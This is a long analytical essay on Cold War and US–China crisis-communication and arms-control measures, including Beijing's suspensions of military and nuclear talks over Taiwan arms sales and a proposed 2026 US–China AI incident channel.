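Only the hotline clearly came before talks on limiting long-range missiles, but it is weak evidence for the first-step argument. The test ban followed the hotline agreement within seven weeks, before the line was working, so experience of using it cannot have contributed to the ban. The missile talks, SALT, did not begin until November 1969, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and Coe and Vaynman credit their success to satellites.

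The agreements of 1971 and 1988 came out of arms talks that were already under way, which is nearly the reverse of the argument that such measures are a first step toward arms control. The launch agreement did come into force three years before the treaty it was drafted for, and it may have given negotiators some confidence that the procedure worked. The centers made later treaties easier to carry out by providing an existing channel for their notices, but that is a smaller achievement than persuading governments to sign them.

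The centers also depended on the treaties. Russia stopped sending regular updates after it suspended New START in 2023, and Time magazine reported that year that US officials expected its total notices to fall below 10% of the 2019 level. Russia still sent occasional launch notices under the 1988 agreement, and both sides continued to test the line.

A rival explanation is that good relations produce both the small measures and the treaties, so neither causes the other. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that enforcement matters only once both governments are open to a deal. The 1980s fit this view. Reagan proposed launch notices when relations were tense, but the two sides signed an agreement only after relations had improved under Gorbachev.

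Washington and Moscow agreed to the hotline within months of their most dangerous crisis. A study in War on the Rocks finds that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as in better ones. Talks are also not a reliable sign of friendship. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful limits have served several purposes at once, including military advantage.

Fear explains the timing of the hotline and the naval agreement better than trust does, and this is partly true of the centers. A frightening event seems to have been enough to produce a small agreement even when relations were bad, while better relations probably helped with the treaties. Five agreements between the same two countries are too few to separate the effects of fear and better relations with much confidence.

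### From missiles to software

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. That November, Lonergan argued that the channel is better judged as a confidence-building measure than as arms control, because it would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. By that standard, the channel has not failed if both countries keep developing AI as fast as before. Lonergan finds the Cold War a useful but limited guide, since both the rivalry and the technology are different.

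The duty to report a dangerous accident transfers to AI fairly well. US and Chinese experts say in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The 1971 agreement already covered interference with missile-warning systems, whatever caused it. The United States and Russia began exchanging notices about cyber incidents in 2013, so such notices need not concern missiles.

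An AI notice would be harder to verify than notice of a missile test, which a country can check against the announcement with its own satellites and radars. If Beijing told Washington that a malfunctioning program, not the Chinese military, had broken into an American network, Washington might have no quick way to find out whether that was true. Miller warns that a dishonest government could use a hotline to deceive, and AI incidents would give it more opportunities.

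Limits on military AI would be harder still. CNAS described AI in 2021 as a general-purpose technology, closer to the combustion engine than to a missile, and satellites cannot count copies of software. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related dilemma in which governments may want to restrict a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Aircraft posed this problem in the 1920s, when factories that built civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspecting software could also expose its weaknesses, since someone who examined a missile-warning program closely enough to verify a limit might learn how to fool it.

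The trade-off between transparency and security is therefore probably worse for AI than it was for missiles. Satellites solved much of the problem for missile silos, but nothing comparable yet exists for software. Because limits on AI are so hard to verify, small measures are more attractive but also less likely to lead to limits.

Governments controlled the missiles and warships covered by the Cold War agreements, but private companies build the most advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends that US officials work closely with these companies to prepare for talks with China, both for their expertise and to avoid giving away trade or national security secrets, while keeping the companies' own interests in mind. A firm might know about a dangerous malfunction before its government did, so an incident channel would work only if the firm reported the malfunction promptly.

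### Objections in Beijing and Washington

The Cold War model suits Beijing poorly, first because the encounters happen close to China. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US reconnaissance plane about seventy miles from Hainan Island, and the Chinese pilot was lost. Washington complained of unsafe flying. Beijing replied that American surveillance so close to China was itself a threat to its security, according to Pedrozo. Rules for passing each other safely would address the American complaint but leave the surveillance in place, so to Beijing they can look like permission for operations it wants to end. The title of Freeman and McFarland's *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026), an article on why Beijing ignores the hotline, suggests comparing such rules to a seat belt that protects a driver who ought to slow down.

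China made a broader version of this argument in a 2023 paper on nuclear risk, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote. China said preventing crises should come before controlling them, and condemned the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. The Soviet Union had less reason to object because its navy operated around the world, including off the American coasts, so it too benefited from rules that protected ships far from home.

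Pedrozo opposed a US–China naval agreement, arguing that it would treat China's navy as an equal and would not cover the fishing boats and civilian patrol ships responsible for most of the harassment. The first objection is weaker now because China, which had no aircraft carriers when he wrote, has since commissioned three. The second is valid, and negotiators could address it only by including those vessels in the agreement.

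Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia want to overturn the order that the United States calls stable, and that meaningful arms control with them is therefore impossible. This argument is stronger against relying on goodwill than against monitored limits, which in Coe and Vaynman's theory can work even with a state that wants to change the order. It is weaker still against a hotline, since a government that wants to overturn the order can still want to avoid an accidental nuclear war. CNAS (2026) says that talks on military AI could, at best, keep AI from setting off a crisis and help leaders stop one from escalating.

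Two sides can misread each other even when both are trying to be careful. Swaine (2026) helped organize a simulated crisis, described in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. The American team could have sent a message explaining its moves, but the Chinese team would still have had to believe it.

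Some people in China favor Cold War methods. Teng, an expert quoted in China Daily (2026), cited US–Soviet crisis management as a parallel for AI and called for emergency channels. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has suggested confidence-building measures to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents.

China has also accepted much more intrusive arrangements with its neighbors. In 1996, it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit military exercises near their shared borders and to exchange data each year on their forces there. A year later, the same countries agreed to reduce their forces within 100 kilometers of the Chinese border and allow four inspections a year. China also has a missile-launch notification agreement with Russia.

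The border agreements fit the first-step argument better than anything in the US–Soviet record, because the reductions came only a year after the confidence-building measures. But the five countries had no dispute comparable to Taiwan. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that US–China talks can last when they are regular and narrow and both governments see some use in them.

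## Talks and military channels cut and restored over Taiwan since 1992

When Beijing suspended the nuclear talks in July 2024, it had been breaking off contacts over Taiwan for more than thirty years. Three of the four main earlier breaks were responses to arms sales, and the other was a response to a senior American politician's visit to Taipei. Each time, Beijing stopped some of its talks with Washington, always including some about weapons or military safety, and kept others going.

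| US act | What Beijing stopped | What continued | How long the break lasted | What preceded the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of 150 F-16 fighters, September 1992 | Five-power talks on arms sales to the Middle East | Probably the wider Middle East arms control talks | Permanent | The talks never resumed |
| $6.5 billion arms package, October 2008 | Senior military visits, port calls, meetings on nonproliferation | Six-party talks on North Korea | Nearly five months | A new US president took office |
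| $6.4 billion arms package, January 2010 | Many military exchanges, talks on arms control and nonproliferation | Leaders' meetings, economic talks | More than eight months | Preparations for a Chinese state visit |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei, August 2022 | Three sets of military talks, plus cooperation on climate, drugs and crime | Some meetings between defense ministers | 15 months for the military talks | A summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping |

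### The 1992 fighter sale

On September 2, 1992, President George H. W. Bush announced at a General Dynamics factory in Fort Worth, Texas, that the United States would sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. The company had warned in July that it planned to lay off 5,800 workers, and Bush was running for re-election. Administration officials instead cited China's recent acquisition of advanced Su-27 fighters from Russia as the reason for the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992).

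Bush said the F-16 sale "does not change the commitment" of his administration to the three US–China communiqués, according to the USC U.S.-China Institute's *Bush Announces Sale of F-16 Aircraft to Taiwan, 1992* (1992). That was hard to reconcile with the 1982 communiqué, in which Washington said its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity. The Reagan administration had turned that statement into an internal ceiling, known as the "bucket." It started at $680 million a year and was supposed to fall by about $20 million annually, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *Chinese Reactions to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2012). On that schedule, the limit for 1992 would have been around $500 million, while the F-16 deal was worth nearly $6 billion.

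Beijing responded with linkage, the practice of making progress on one issue depend on concessions on another. The Independent reported that a Chinese vice foreign minister, Liu Huaqiu, summoned the US ambassador and told him that if the sale went ahead, Beijing "would find it difficult to stay" in its arms control talks with the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council. Since the Gulf War, the five had been discussing how to slow the flow of weapons to the Middle East. Two weeks after Bush's speech, China told Washington that it would not attend the talks.

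News reports disagreed about which talks China was refusing to attend. A Reuters story in The Independent reported that China was boycotting the multilateral Middle East talks that had just opened in Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *China to Skip U.N. Talks on Mideast Arms* reported that China was taking part in those talks and refusing only the separate five-power meetings. The Los Angeles Times report is more likely to be right, because it distinguishes the two forums and matches what Liu had threatened.

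China's choice of target made some sense. Washington wanted China to restrain its arms exports to a tense region but, in Beijing's view, had just refused to restrain its own. The five-power talks never resumed, though the F-16 sale may not have been the reason. The five powers had set no date for their next meeting when China withdrew, and nine days after the Taiwan announcement Bush announced the sale of 72 F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia. The talks may already have been failing, in which case China gave up little by leaving.

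### The suspensions of 2008 and 2010

Beijing usually reacts when Washington announces a sale, which can be years before the weapons arrive. US law requires the executive branch to notify Congress 30 days before a large sale, such as major defense equipment worth $14 million or more. The US-Taiwan Business Council, a trade group that favors the sales, points out that this notice is the only step that forces Washington to publicly acknowledge a government-to-government sale. Beijing particularly dislikes sales through government channels because they look like official relations with Taiwan.

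On October 3, 2008, the George W. Bush administration notified Congress of an arms package for Taiwan worth about $6.5 billion, including Patriot missiles and Apache attack helicopters. Three days later, the Pentagon said China had canceled or postponed several exchanges, including a senior general's visit to the United States, naval port calls, and meetings on stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

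China continued some work on that last subject. In December it hosted another round of the six-party talks on North Korea's nuclear program, which included the United States and which Beijing wanted for its own reasons. Mid-level defense talks resumed in Beijing at the end of February 2009, a month after Barack Obama took office, although Washington had not withdrawn the package.

The next break also followed a US decision to sell arms to Taiwan. On January 29, 2010, the Obama administration notified Congress of a $6.4 billion package, and the next day Beijing said it was suspending many military exchanges and postponing vice-ministerial talks on security, arms control and nonproliferation. It also threatened to sanction the companies involved. In June it turned down a visit by Robert Gates, the US defense secretary.

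But that April, China's president, Hu Jintao, flew to Washington for Obama's summit on nuclear security, and in May the two governments held their annual strategic and economic talks in Beijing. So even at the height of the protest, Hu was willing to discuss nuclear material in a large international meeting, but he withheld the bilateral talks and contact between the two armed forces. Military meetings resumed in October, and Gates finally reached Beijing in January 2011, days before Hu's state visit to the United States.

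Neither suspension led Washington to cancel an arms package. The US-Taiwan Business Council argues that Beijing's pressure instead made Washington slower to approve the next sale, and in 2012 it complained of "periodic de facto freezes" on arms for Taiwan. There is some support for this, since Taiwan began asking for 66 newer F-16s in 2006 and Washington did not approve them until 2019. However, the Council itself attributes China's growing confidence to Washington's need for Chinese help over North Korea, Iran and the financial crisis. If that is right, the pressure came mostly from those issues, and the loss of a few port calls and generals' visits added little.

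### What the channels do

The US and Chinese militaries have set up several communication channels, each for a different purpose. None is much like the Moscow–Washington hotline.

The oldest of these channels is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, which sets up regular meetings where naval and air officers review recent encounters at sea and in the air and discuss how to make such encounters safer. It was not designed for emergencies. The meetings resemble the annual reviews under the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, but those reviews enforced detailed rules, while the 1998 agreement contains no rules for ships' captains.

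In November 2014, the two defense ministries signed a memorandum on rules for safe air and maritime encounters. It covered ships at first, and a supplement on aircraft followed in September 2015. Under these voluntary rules, crews should keep a safe distance, communicate by radio and avoid actions such as simulated attacks. The maritime meetings now include a yearly review of how well each side has followed the rules. If Beijing cancels the meetings, the rules stay in force, but the two sides lose their regular chance to complain about violations.

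The Defense Telephone Link, a secure line between the Pentagon and China's defense ministry agreed on in 2008, is for urgent matters. One side has to request a call, and the other has to accept it. Even an accepted call may not reach the most important decision-maker. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes the Chinese minister's role as largely ceremonial, whereas the US defense secretary is in the chain of command. Calls between theater commanders, who direct the forces in a region, would be more useful in a clash near Taiwan.

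The newest channel is the Crisis Communications Working Group, which first met in October 2020. Zhou Bo's *US and China should learn from the Cold War* calls the meeting unusual because officials discussed "crisis" for the first time, whereas earlier talks had been about "accidents." Zhou writes that for two decades before that, talks had kept running into the dispute over whether American ships and aircraft should be near China at all. When the Americans asked Chinese ships to keep their distance, the Chinese answered, "You are safest when you stay away."

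Arms sales to Taiwan have not always led Beijing to cancel military talks. The working group first met on October 28 and 29, two days after the Trump administration notified Congress of a $2.4 billion sale of anti-ship missiles to Taiwan and a week after it gave notice of another $1.8 billion in arms. Beijing announced sanctions on American arms companies but went ahead with the meeting. Together the two sales were worth about two-thirds as much as the 2010 package, over which Beijing had suspended most military exchanges with Washington. Beijing may have been more concerned with avoiding an accidental clash in the last days of a tense US election campaign than with protesting more strongly.

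### Pelosi's visit and the balloon

In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi became the first Speaker of the House to visit Taiwan in 25 years. China held large military exercises around the island, and on August 5 its Foreign Ministry announced eight measures against the United States. China canceled three sets of military talks: calls between theater commanders, the annual policy talks between the two defense ministries, and the meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

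This was the widest of the four breaks. It did not follow an arms sale, so a promise to stop selling weapons would not have prevented it. Biden also could not have reliably promised Beijing that there would be no visits, since the Speaker belongs to a separate branch of government.

Beijing did not announce an end to the telephone link or renounce the 2014 rules. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin met his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, in Cambodia that November. Climate talks restarted after Biden and Xi met in Bali the same month.

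Three months later, on February 4, 2023, a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the country. Washington said it was for surveillance, and Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei, but China refused. Its defense ministry later said this was because the United States had used force and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

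American officials see a crisis line as a tool for times when relations are bad. Johnson and Kosygin used the Washington–Moscow hotline during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, and their messages were not always polite. Beijing appears to treat a conversation between defense chiefs partly as a sign that relations are acceptable, so in its view, accepting one too soon after a dispute would excuse the act that caused it.

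As with the balloon, American officials had trouble getting Chinese officials to answer after the 2001 aircraft collision near Hainan, seven years before the defense link existed. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said that the few times Washington had used its hotlines to Beijing, they had rung for hours in an empty room. A more secure telephone would not have helped in any of these cases, because China would have needed an official with both a duty to answer and the authority to say something.

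### How the contacts came back

On November 15, 2023, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed to restore high-level military contact and the three sets of military talks that Beijing had canceled. One obstacle had disappeared in October, when Xi removed Li Shangfu, who had been defense minister since March. Li had been under US sanctions since 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons, and Beijing had cited the sanctions when it refused to let him meet Austin in June.

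Defense officials held policy talks in Washington in January 2024, and the maritime meetings restarted in April. Austin spoke to the new minister, Dong Jun, later that month. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) describes the call as part of a wider set of renewed conversations between the two governments. Austin and Dong met in Singapore at the end of May.

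Flying also became safer at about the same time. Robertson reports that Chinese forces grew more aggressive toward American ones after Pelosi's visit, and that it took the summit to stop the intercepts. But in October 2023 the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky intercepts of US aircraft since the fall of 2021, more than in the previous ten years. The increase therefore seems to have begun well before Beijing canceled any talks, which weakens the case that the channels prevent dangerous incidents. The simplest explanation is that Xi wanted better relations in late 2023 and that both the pilots and the negotiators got new instructions.

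Beijing cut some of the restored contacts and kept others. It broke off the nuclear talks over Taiwan in July 2024, a decision covered in the Arms Control Association's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, but kept the military ones. The head of China's Southern Theater Command went to a defense conference in Hawaii that September. In October, the Biden administration approved sales of air defense systems and radars to Taiwan, together worth up to about $2 billion. In November, Dong refused to see Austin at a meeting of defense ministers in Laos, and Beijing cited the arms sales. Yet the maritime officers held their annual meeting that month, and Biden and Xi had just agreed in Peru that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons.

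According to Robertson, a senior US defense official doubted that the arms sales were Dong's real reason for refusing to meet Austin in Laos, and noted that Beijing had previously blamed sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi. This could mean that Taiwan is a convenient excuse for a government that does not much value military talks, or that Beijing sincerely objects to several American policies and has only a few ways to show it. The Laos case does not show which is true, because China lost almost nothing by refusing one meeting with a defense secretary who was about to leave office. The two countries' defense ministers next met in Malaysia in October 2025, with Pete Hegseth in Austin's place.

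According to Robertson, American officials admit that the talks accomplish little but argue that such powerful armed forces should speak regularly. If the talks accomplish little, that may also explain why Beijing cuts them so readily, since it can make a serious protest without losing trade, investment or a summit.

### The 2026 memorandum

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced an agreement between the two militaries to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible," according to Xinhua's bulletin *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) notes that the Chinese statement was a page long and gave few details. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level contacts as an effort to make stability "more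 durable and institutionalized." But the 1998 maritime agreement was already an institution, and Beijing canceled its meetings in 2022. The memorandum would improve on the existing channels mainly if it specified who has to answer a call and how quickly, and kept that duty in force during political disputes.

The Crisis Communications Working Group met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei, a deputy bureau director in the Chinese military's international office, led the Chinese side. They discussed "additional channels" for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

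China's account was more political. Chen Xi, a defense ministry spokesman, said the officials had discussed how to carry out the two presidents' consensus and avoid miscalculation. He said he hoped the talks would contribute to a "relationship of strategic stability," the phrase from the May summit. Asked about reports that the US defense secretary and the commander of US forces in the Pacific might soon visit China, Chen said only that the two sides were coordinating on dialogue at different levels (Global Times 2026). Neither account mentioned the memorandum.

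The Pentagon calls the working group annual, but Beijing counted this meeting as the group's fourth. If the count starts in October 2020, the group has met four times in six years.

The maritime talks have been more regular lately. Officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from November 18 to 20, where they reviewed the past year's record under the 2014 encounter rules, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). Contact has also reached the commander most directly responsible for Taiwan, General Yang Zhibin of China's Eastern Theater Command. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that he led a delegation to a conference of defense chiefs in Canada that the US Pacific Command co-hosted, and that the delegation met separately with American representatives.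 These contacts took place while a large arms package for Taiwan was on hold, so they do not show whether contact would survive a new sale.

Negotiators had hoped to finish the memorandum before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Four days before the meeting, Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian magazine *Profil*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that disagreements inside the Trump administration were slowing the talks. The claim is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources. If the report is correct, this delay came from Washington rather than from Beijing's anger over Taiwan. At a three-way summit with the United States and Russia in Shenzhen, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms. The Chinese reports published on November 20 describe the Shanghai talks, and Global Times also covers the summits, but none mentions a signing, so the memorandum was apparently still unsigned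 that day.

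## The 2023 nuclear consultations and their suspension in 2024

The nuclear talks that Beijing suspended in July 2024 had consisted of a single meeting. On November 6, 2023, Sun Xiaobo, head of the arms control department in China's Foreign Ministry, met Mallory Stewart, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, in Washington. China then turned down a second meeting, and by May 2024 US officials had said so publicly. Beijing apparently did not blame arms sales to Taiwan until July 17, so the talks may already have ended for other reasons.

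### What each side wanted

The two governments agreed to the meeting while Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, was visiting the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US to hold arms control and non-proliferation consultations* (2023). *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) reports that officials from the two countries had last discussed arms control in Beijing in 2018. One purpose of the session was to set a good tone for the upcoming meeting between Biden and Xi near San Francisco.

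In June 2023, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, asked Beijing for details of the size and scope of its nuclear forces, notice of missile launches, and more openness about its buildup. He complained that Beijing would not "compartmentalize," meaning it would not keep nuclear talks going regardless of other disputes. So five months before the talks began, American officials were already worried that Beijing would tie them to other disputes.

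China's aims are harder to establish. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's published summary of the meeting, *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), lists the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), cooperation among the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes, export controls, the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and security in outer space. It does not list China's own arsenal. Sun's delegation also called for "mutual respect" and asked each side to respect the other's "sovereignty, security and development interests." When Chinese diplomats speak of sovereignty to Americans, they usually have Taiwan in mind, so Beijing probably raised the issue, politely, at the first session.

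The State Department's readout instead stressed Chinese nuclear transparency and "practical measures" to reduce risks in the nuclear field and in space.

Both governments described the discussion as candid. A senior US official gave a franker account the next day in Reuters' *US says China reveals little in arms control talks*. The official called the meeting constructive simply because it took place, but would not call it "substantive," since that "implies more of a back-and-forth than occurred." The official said the Americans had learned nothing new about China's forces or doctrine, and the two sides had not agreed to meet again.

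Nine days later, the two presidents seemed to settle that last point. According to the White House, Biden and Xi agreed on "ongoing working-level consultations" on several subjects, including arms control. If that account is accurate, Xi had accepted further meetings in principle, and his government either changed its mind over the winter or never gave the promise much weight.

### The American proposals and the Chinese one

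Liang and Kuramitsu (2024), in *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, list three ideas that US officials said they had put forward in November:

- advance notice of missile launches
- a crisis hotline
- "deconfliction" in space, which roughly means keeping the two countries' satellites out of dangerous encounters

All three are confidence-building measures. In the Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024), Stewart described launch notices as a minimal step and noted that China already had such an agreement with Russia. Beijing therefore had no objection in principle to notifying another nuclear power of its tests. It may have seen more risk in notifying the United States, because American ships and aircraft could use the notice to position their sensors in advance. But no Chinese official seems to have given that or any other reason in reply to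 the proposal itself.

In January 2024, Pranay Vaddi, the White House's top arms control official, said Washington was "still waiting" to see whether China would respond. In February, the senior arms control official at China's Foreign Ministry called on the United States to adopt a no-first-use policy, and Beijing suggested that the nuclear powers negotiate a treaty not to use nuclear weapons first against each other.

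American officials neither rejected the treaty nor took it up. Stewart said in April that she would "love to" discuss it, mainly to ask how the pledge fitted with China's buildup. In May, Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, told senators that US agencies would have to discuss the proposal. Vaddi said in June that Washington would not "shy away" from the subject, then suggested that China raise it among the five NPT nuclear powers (Liang 2024, *Biden Arms Policy Stays Course Despite Buildup*).

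Washington wanted information that Beijing preferred to keep secret, and had long refused to make the no-first-use pledge that Beijing sought. A second meeting might have produced a trade, such as launch notices in exchange for a serious discussion of no first use. There is no public sign that either government suggested one.

### From the first refusal to the suspension

The arms sales overlapped with China's refusals to meet on nuclear arms control. *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control* (Hammer, 2024) contains the State Department's first clear statement that China had declined. The Arms Control Association lists the sales.

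| Date | Nuclear talks | US support for Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | | Electronics and related services, $300 million |
| January 2024 | Vaddi says Washington is still waiting for a reply | |
| February | | Electronics and related services, $75 million |
| April | Stewart says China has not taken up launch notices | Law providing $2 billion in military financing |
| May 1 | State Department says China has declined a second meeting | |
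| May 15 | Jenkins repeats this to the Senate | |
| June 5 | | F-16 spare and repair parts, $300 million |
| June 18 | | Drones and loitering munitions, $360 million |
| July 17 | China announces the suspension | |

News reports of the suspension understated the June sales. AFP's *US regrets China decision to suspend arms talks* (2024) described two sales worth about $300 million, mostly F-16 parts. That figure matches the June 5 announcement alone and seems to leave out the drones, which were arguably more threatening to Beijing. The drones were loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it, and Taiwan could use them against an invading force.

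Even with the drones, the four 2024 sales totaled just over $1 billion, about a sixth of the 2010 package that led Beijing to suspend military exchanges. In October 2020, China went ahead with new military crisis talks days after Washington announced sales worth four times the 2024 total. The size of the 2024 sales therefore does little to explain the suspension.

The April financing law may have mattered more. It set aside twice the combined value of the four sales, and it used a program that normally helps sovereign states buy American weapons. Washington had first offered Taiwan money from this program only the previous August, when it offered $80 million. Beijing regards Taiwan as a province, so it would object to the program as well as to the amount. But Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian did not mention the law when he announced the suspension, so its role is a guess.

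Lin made the announcement at a regular press conference, which the Chinese Foreign Ministry transcribed in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024). A reporter from China News Service, a state news agency, asked him about American complaints that China had declined a new round and had not replied to the US suggestions. Chinese state media often ask questions that the ministry wants to answer, and this one let Lin give Beijing's account of events that US officials had been describing for weeks.

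He complained that Washington had kept selling weapons to Taiwan and had also done other "things" that badly damaged China's core interests and trust between the two countries. He did not name the other things. He said these actions had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere," so China had decided to "hold off discussion" of a new round.

Lin's condition for returning to the talks was less specific than his complaint. He said the United States "must respect China's core interests and create necessary conditions for dialogue." Chinese officials always count Taiwan among their core interests, but they also include Communist Party rule and economic development. Lin did not say that Washington had to end the arms sales or cancel any of them. This left Beijing free to return whenever it liked, but gave Washington no specific step to take.

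That day he also announced visa restrictions on US officials, in response to American restrictions over human rights, and attacked Washington's efforts to keep advanced chips out of China. It is reasonable to suppose some of these disputes were among the unnamed "things," though he did not connect them to the nuclear talks.

### The comparison with Russia

Within hours, State Department spokesman Matthew Miller responded that China had chosen "to follow Russia's lead" in treating arms control as impossible while the two countries had other disputes. He said this undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely. In the longer version of his remarks in VOA's *PRC Suspends Nuclear Arms Talks With the United States*, he added that Washington would keep strengthening its partners' defenses but remained open to "concrete risk-reduction measures." In effect, he offered to resume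 the talks without changing anything Lin had complained about.

The comparison with Russia is partly fair, because both countries used nuclear diplomacy to protest US help for a third party. Russia had suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and refused talks on what would follow the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. But Russia gave up much more than China did. It stopped inspections and data exchanges that the treaty required, while China withdrew from consultations that had produced no agreement and, by Washington's account, hardly any information.

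Washington had also linked nuclear talks to other disputes. It broke off strategic stability talks with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). An invasion is a far stronger reason than a sale of aircraft parts, but Miller criticized China on the assumption that governments should keep nuclear talks separate from other disputes.

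### Whether the talks had already failed

A week after Lin's announcement, Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that favors nuclear reductions, argued that Taiwan was only part of the explanation. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) emphasizes the acts that Lin complained about but did not name, and connects them to years of tariffs, technology restrictions and military activity near China. He also thinks two meetings had disappointed Chinese officials.

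One was the meeting in Washington. The Americans had hoped to learn about China's future forces and did not, which is well documented because US officials complained openly. Kulacki believes the Chinese had hoped for a sign that the United States might give up "strategic competition" in favor of the cooperative idea of security in Beijing's readout, and saw none, though he says only that this was "apparently" so.

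The other meeting, held in Shanghai in March 2024, was a Track 2 dialogue, in which experts and former officials meet without negotiating for their governments. Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory who still advised the country's leaders, headed the Chinese group. According to David Santoro, the American organizer, the Chinese participants said China would never use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan, and was not trying to match the US arsenal.

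The Chinese participants reacted badly to the Americans' message. One of them, a veteran of these dialogues, told Kulacki's organization that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. Kulacki reports that senior officials received summaries of the Chinese experts' views, and he considers it "highly likely" that those views influenced the suspension.

This last step is the weakest, because Kulacki quotes one unnamed participant and acknowledges that others were less gloomy. China also sent 17 people to Shanghai, along with a group of young scientists and analysts, and insisted on a session for young scholars over American objections. Kulacki treats this as an investment in future negotiations, which Beijing would be unlikely to make if it had given up on the talks. Perhaps Chinese officials had given up on the Biden administration but were still interested in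 the subject.

The sequence of events supports Kulacki's broader point better than the Shanghai meeting does. When the State Department said on May 1 that China had declined a second round, the Chinese embassy's spokesman, Liu Pengyu, told Washington to stop its "megaphone diplomacy" and repeated China's usual position that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut them first. In the remarks that Hammer quotes, Liu did not mention Taiwan, even though an arms sale had supposedly soured the atmosphere.

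The talks had stopped before Beijing publicly blamed Taiwan, and the two June announcements cannot have caused a refusal that was at least five weeks old. The announcements may have made Beijing more determined to refuse, or given it a convenient time to explain why. The earlier sales and the April financing law remain possible causes, since Lin referred to "the past weeks and months" and Chinese diplomats may have complained about Taiwan in private long before he did so in public.

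The two governments also disagreed over American nuclear policy. On June 7, Vaddi said the United States might need to deploy more nuclear weapons in the coming years if its rivals' arsenals kept growing, and that new presidential guidance took account of China's buildup. Four days later, Lin accused Washington of using China as "a convenient pretext" for expanding its arsenal. This dispute came too late to explain the original refusal, but it concerned the subject of the talks and would have given Beijing less reason to reconsider.

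Chinese and American officials still met in Geneva on May 14 to discuss AI, and their defense ministers met in Singapore on May 31 with nuclear weapons on the agenda. This suggests that American support for Taiwan was not enough by itself to stop serious talks. More likely, Beijing saw little to gain from a second nuclear meeting at which the Americans would again ask about its forces, and Taiwan made refusing easier to justify. Taiwan may also have made accepting harder, since agreeing to a new round during a run of arms sales could have looked weak at home. The public evidence is not enough to separate these two effects.

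### The missile tests of 2024 and 2026

China notified the United States, France, Australia and New Zealand of its missile test of September 25, 2024, ten weeks after the suspension, according to the Arms Control Association's *China Conducts Rare ICBM Test Over Pacific*. Washington had proposed this kind of notification in November 2023, and China gave it without an agreement.

Pentagon spokeswoman Sabrina Singh called China's advance notice of its ICBM test "a step in the right direction" and said Washington had pressed China for regular notices of missile and space launches (Bloomberg Law, *US Hails Early Notice of China ICBM Test to Avoid Miscalculation*, 2024). She said the United States had received "some" advance notice but did not say how much. A single notice is less useful than a standing rule requiring notice, because without the rule the other side cannot treat silence as a sign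 that no test is coming.

On July 6, 2026, a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine launched a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. China again gave notice, but the State Department complained that the notice came only hours before the launch and lacked important details (Frontado, 2026, *US says China gave only hours' warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*). The following month, at a disarmament conference in Geneva, the American official Victoria Nibarger said that the countries China warned got "only two hours' notice at best" and that others in the area got none.

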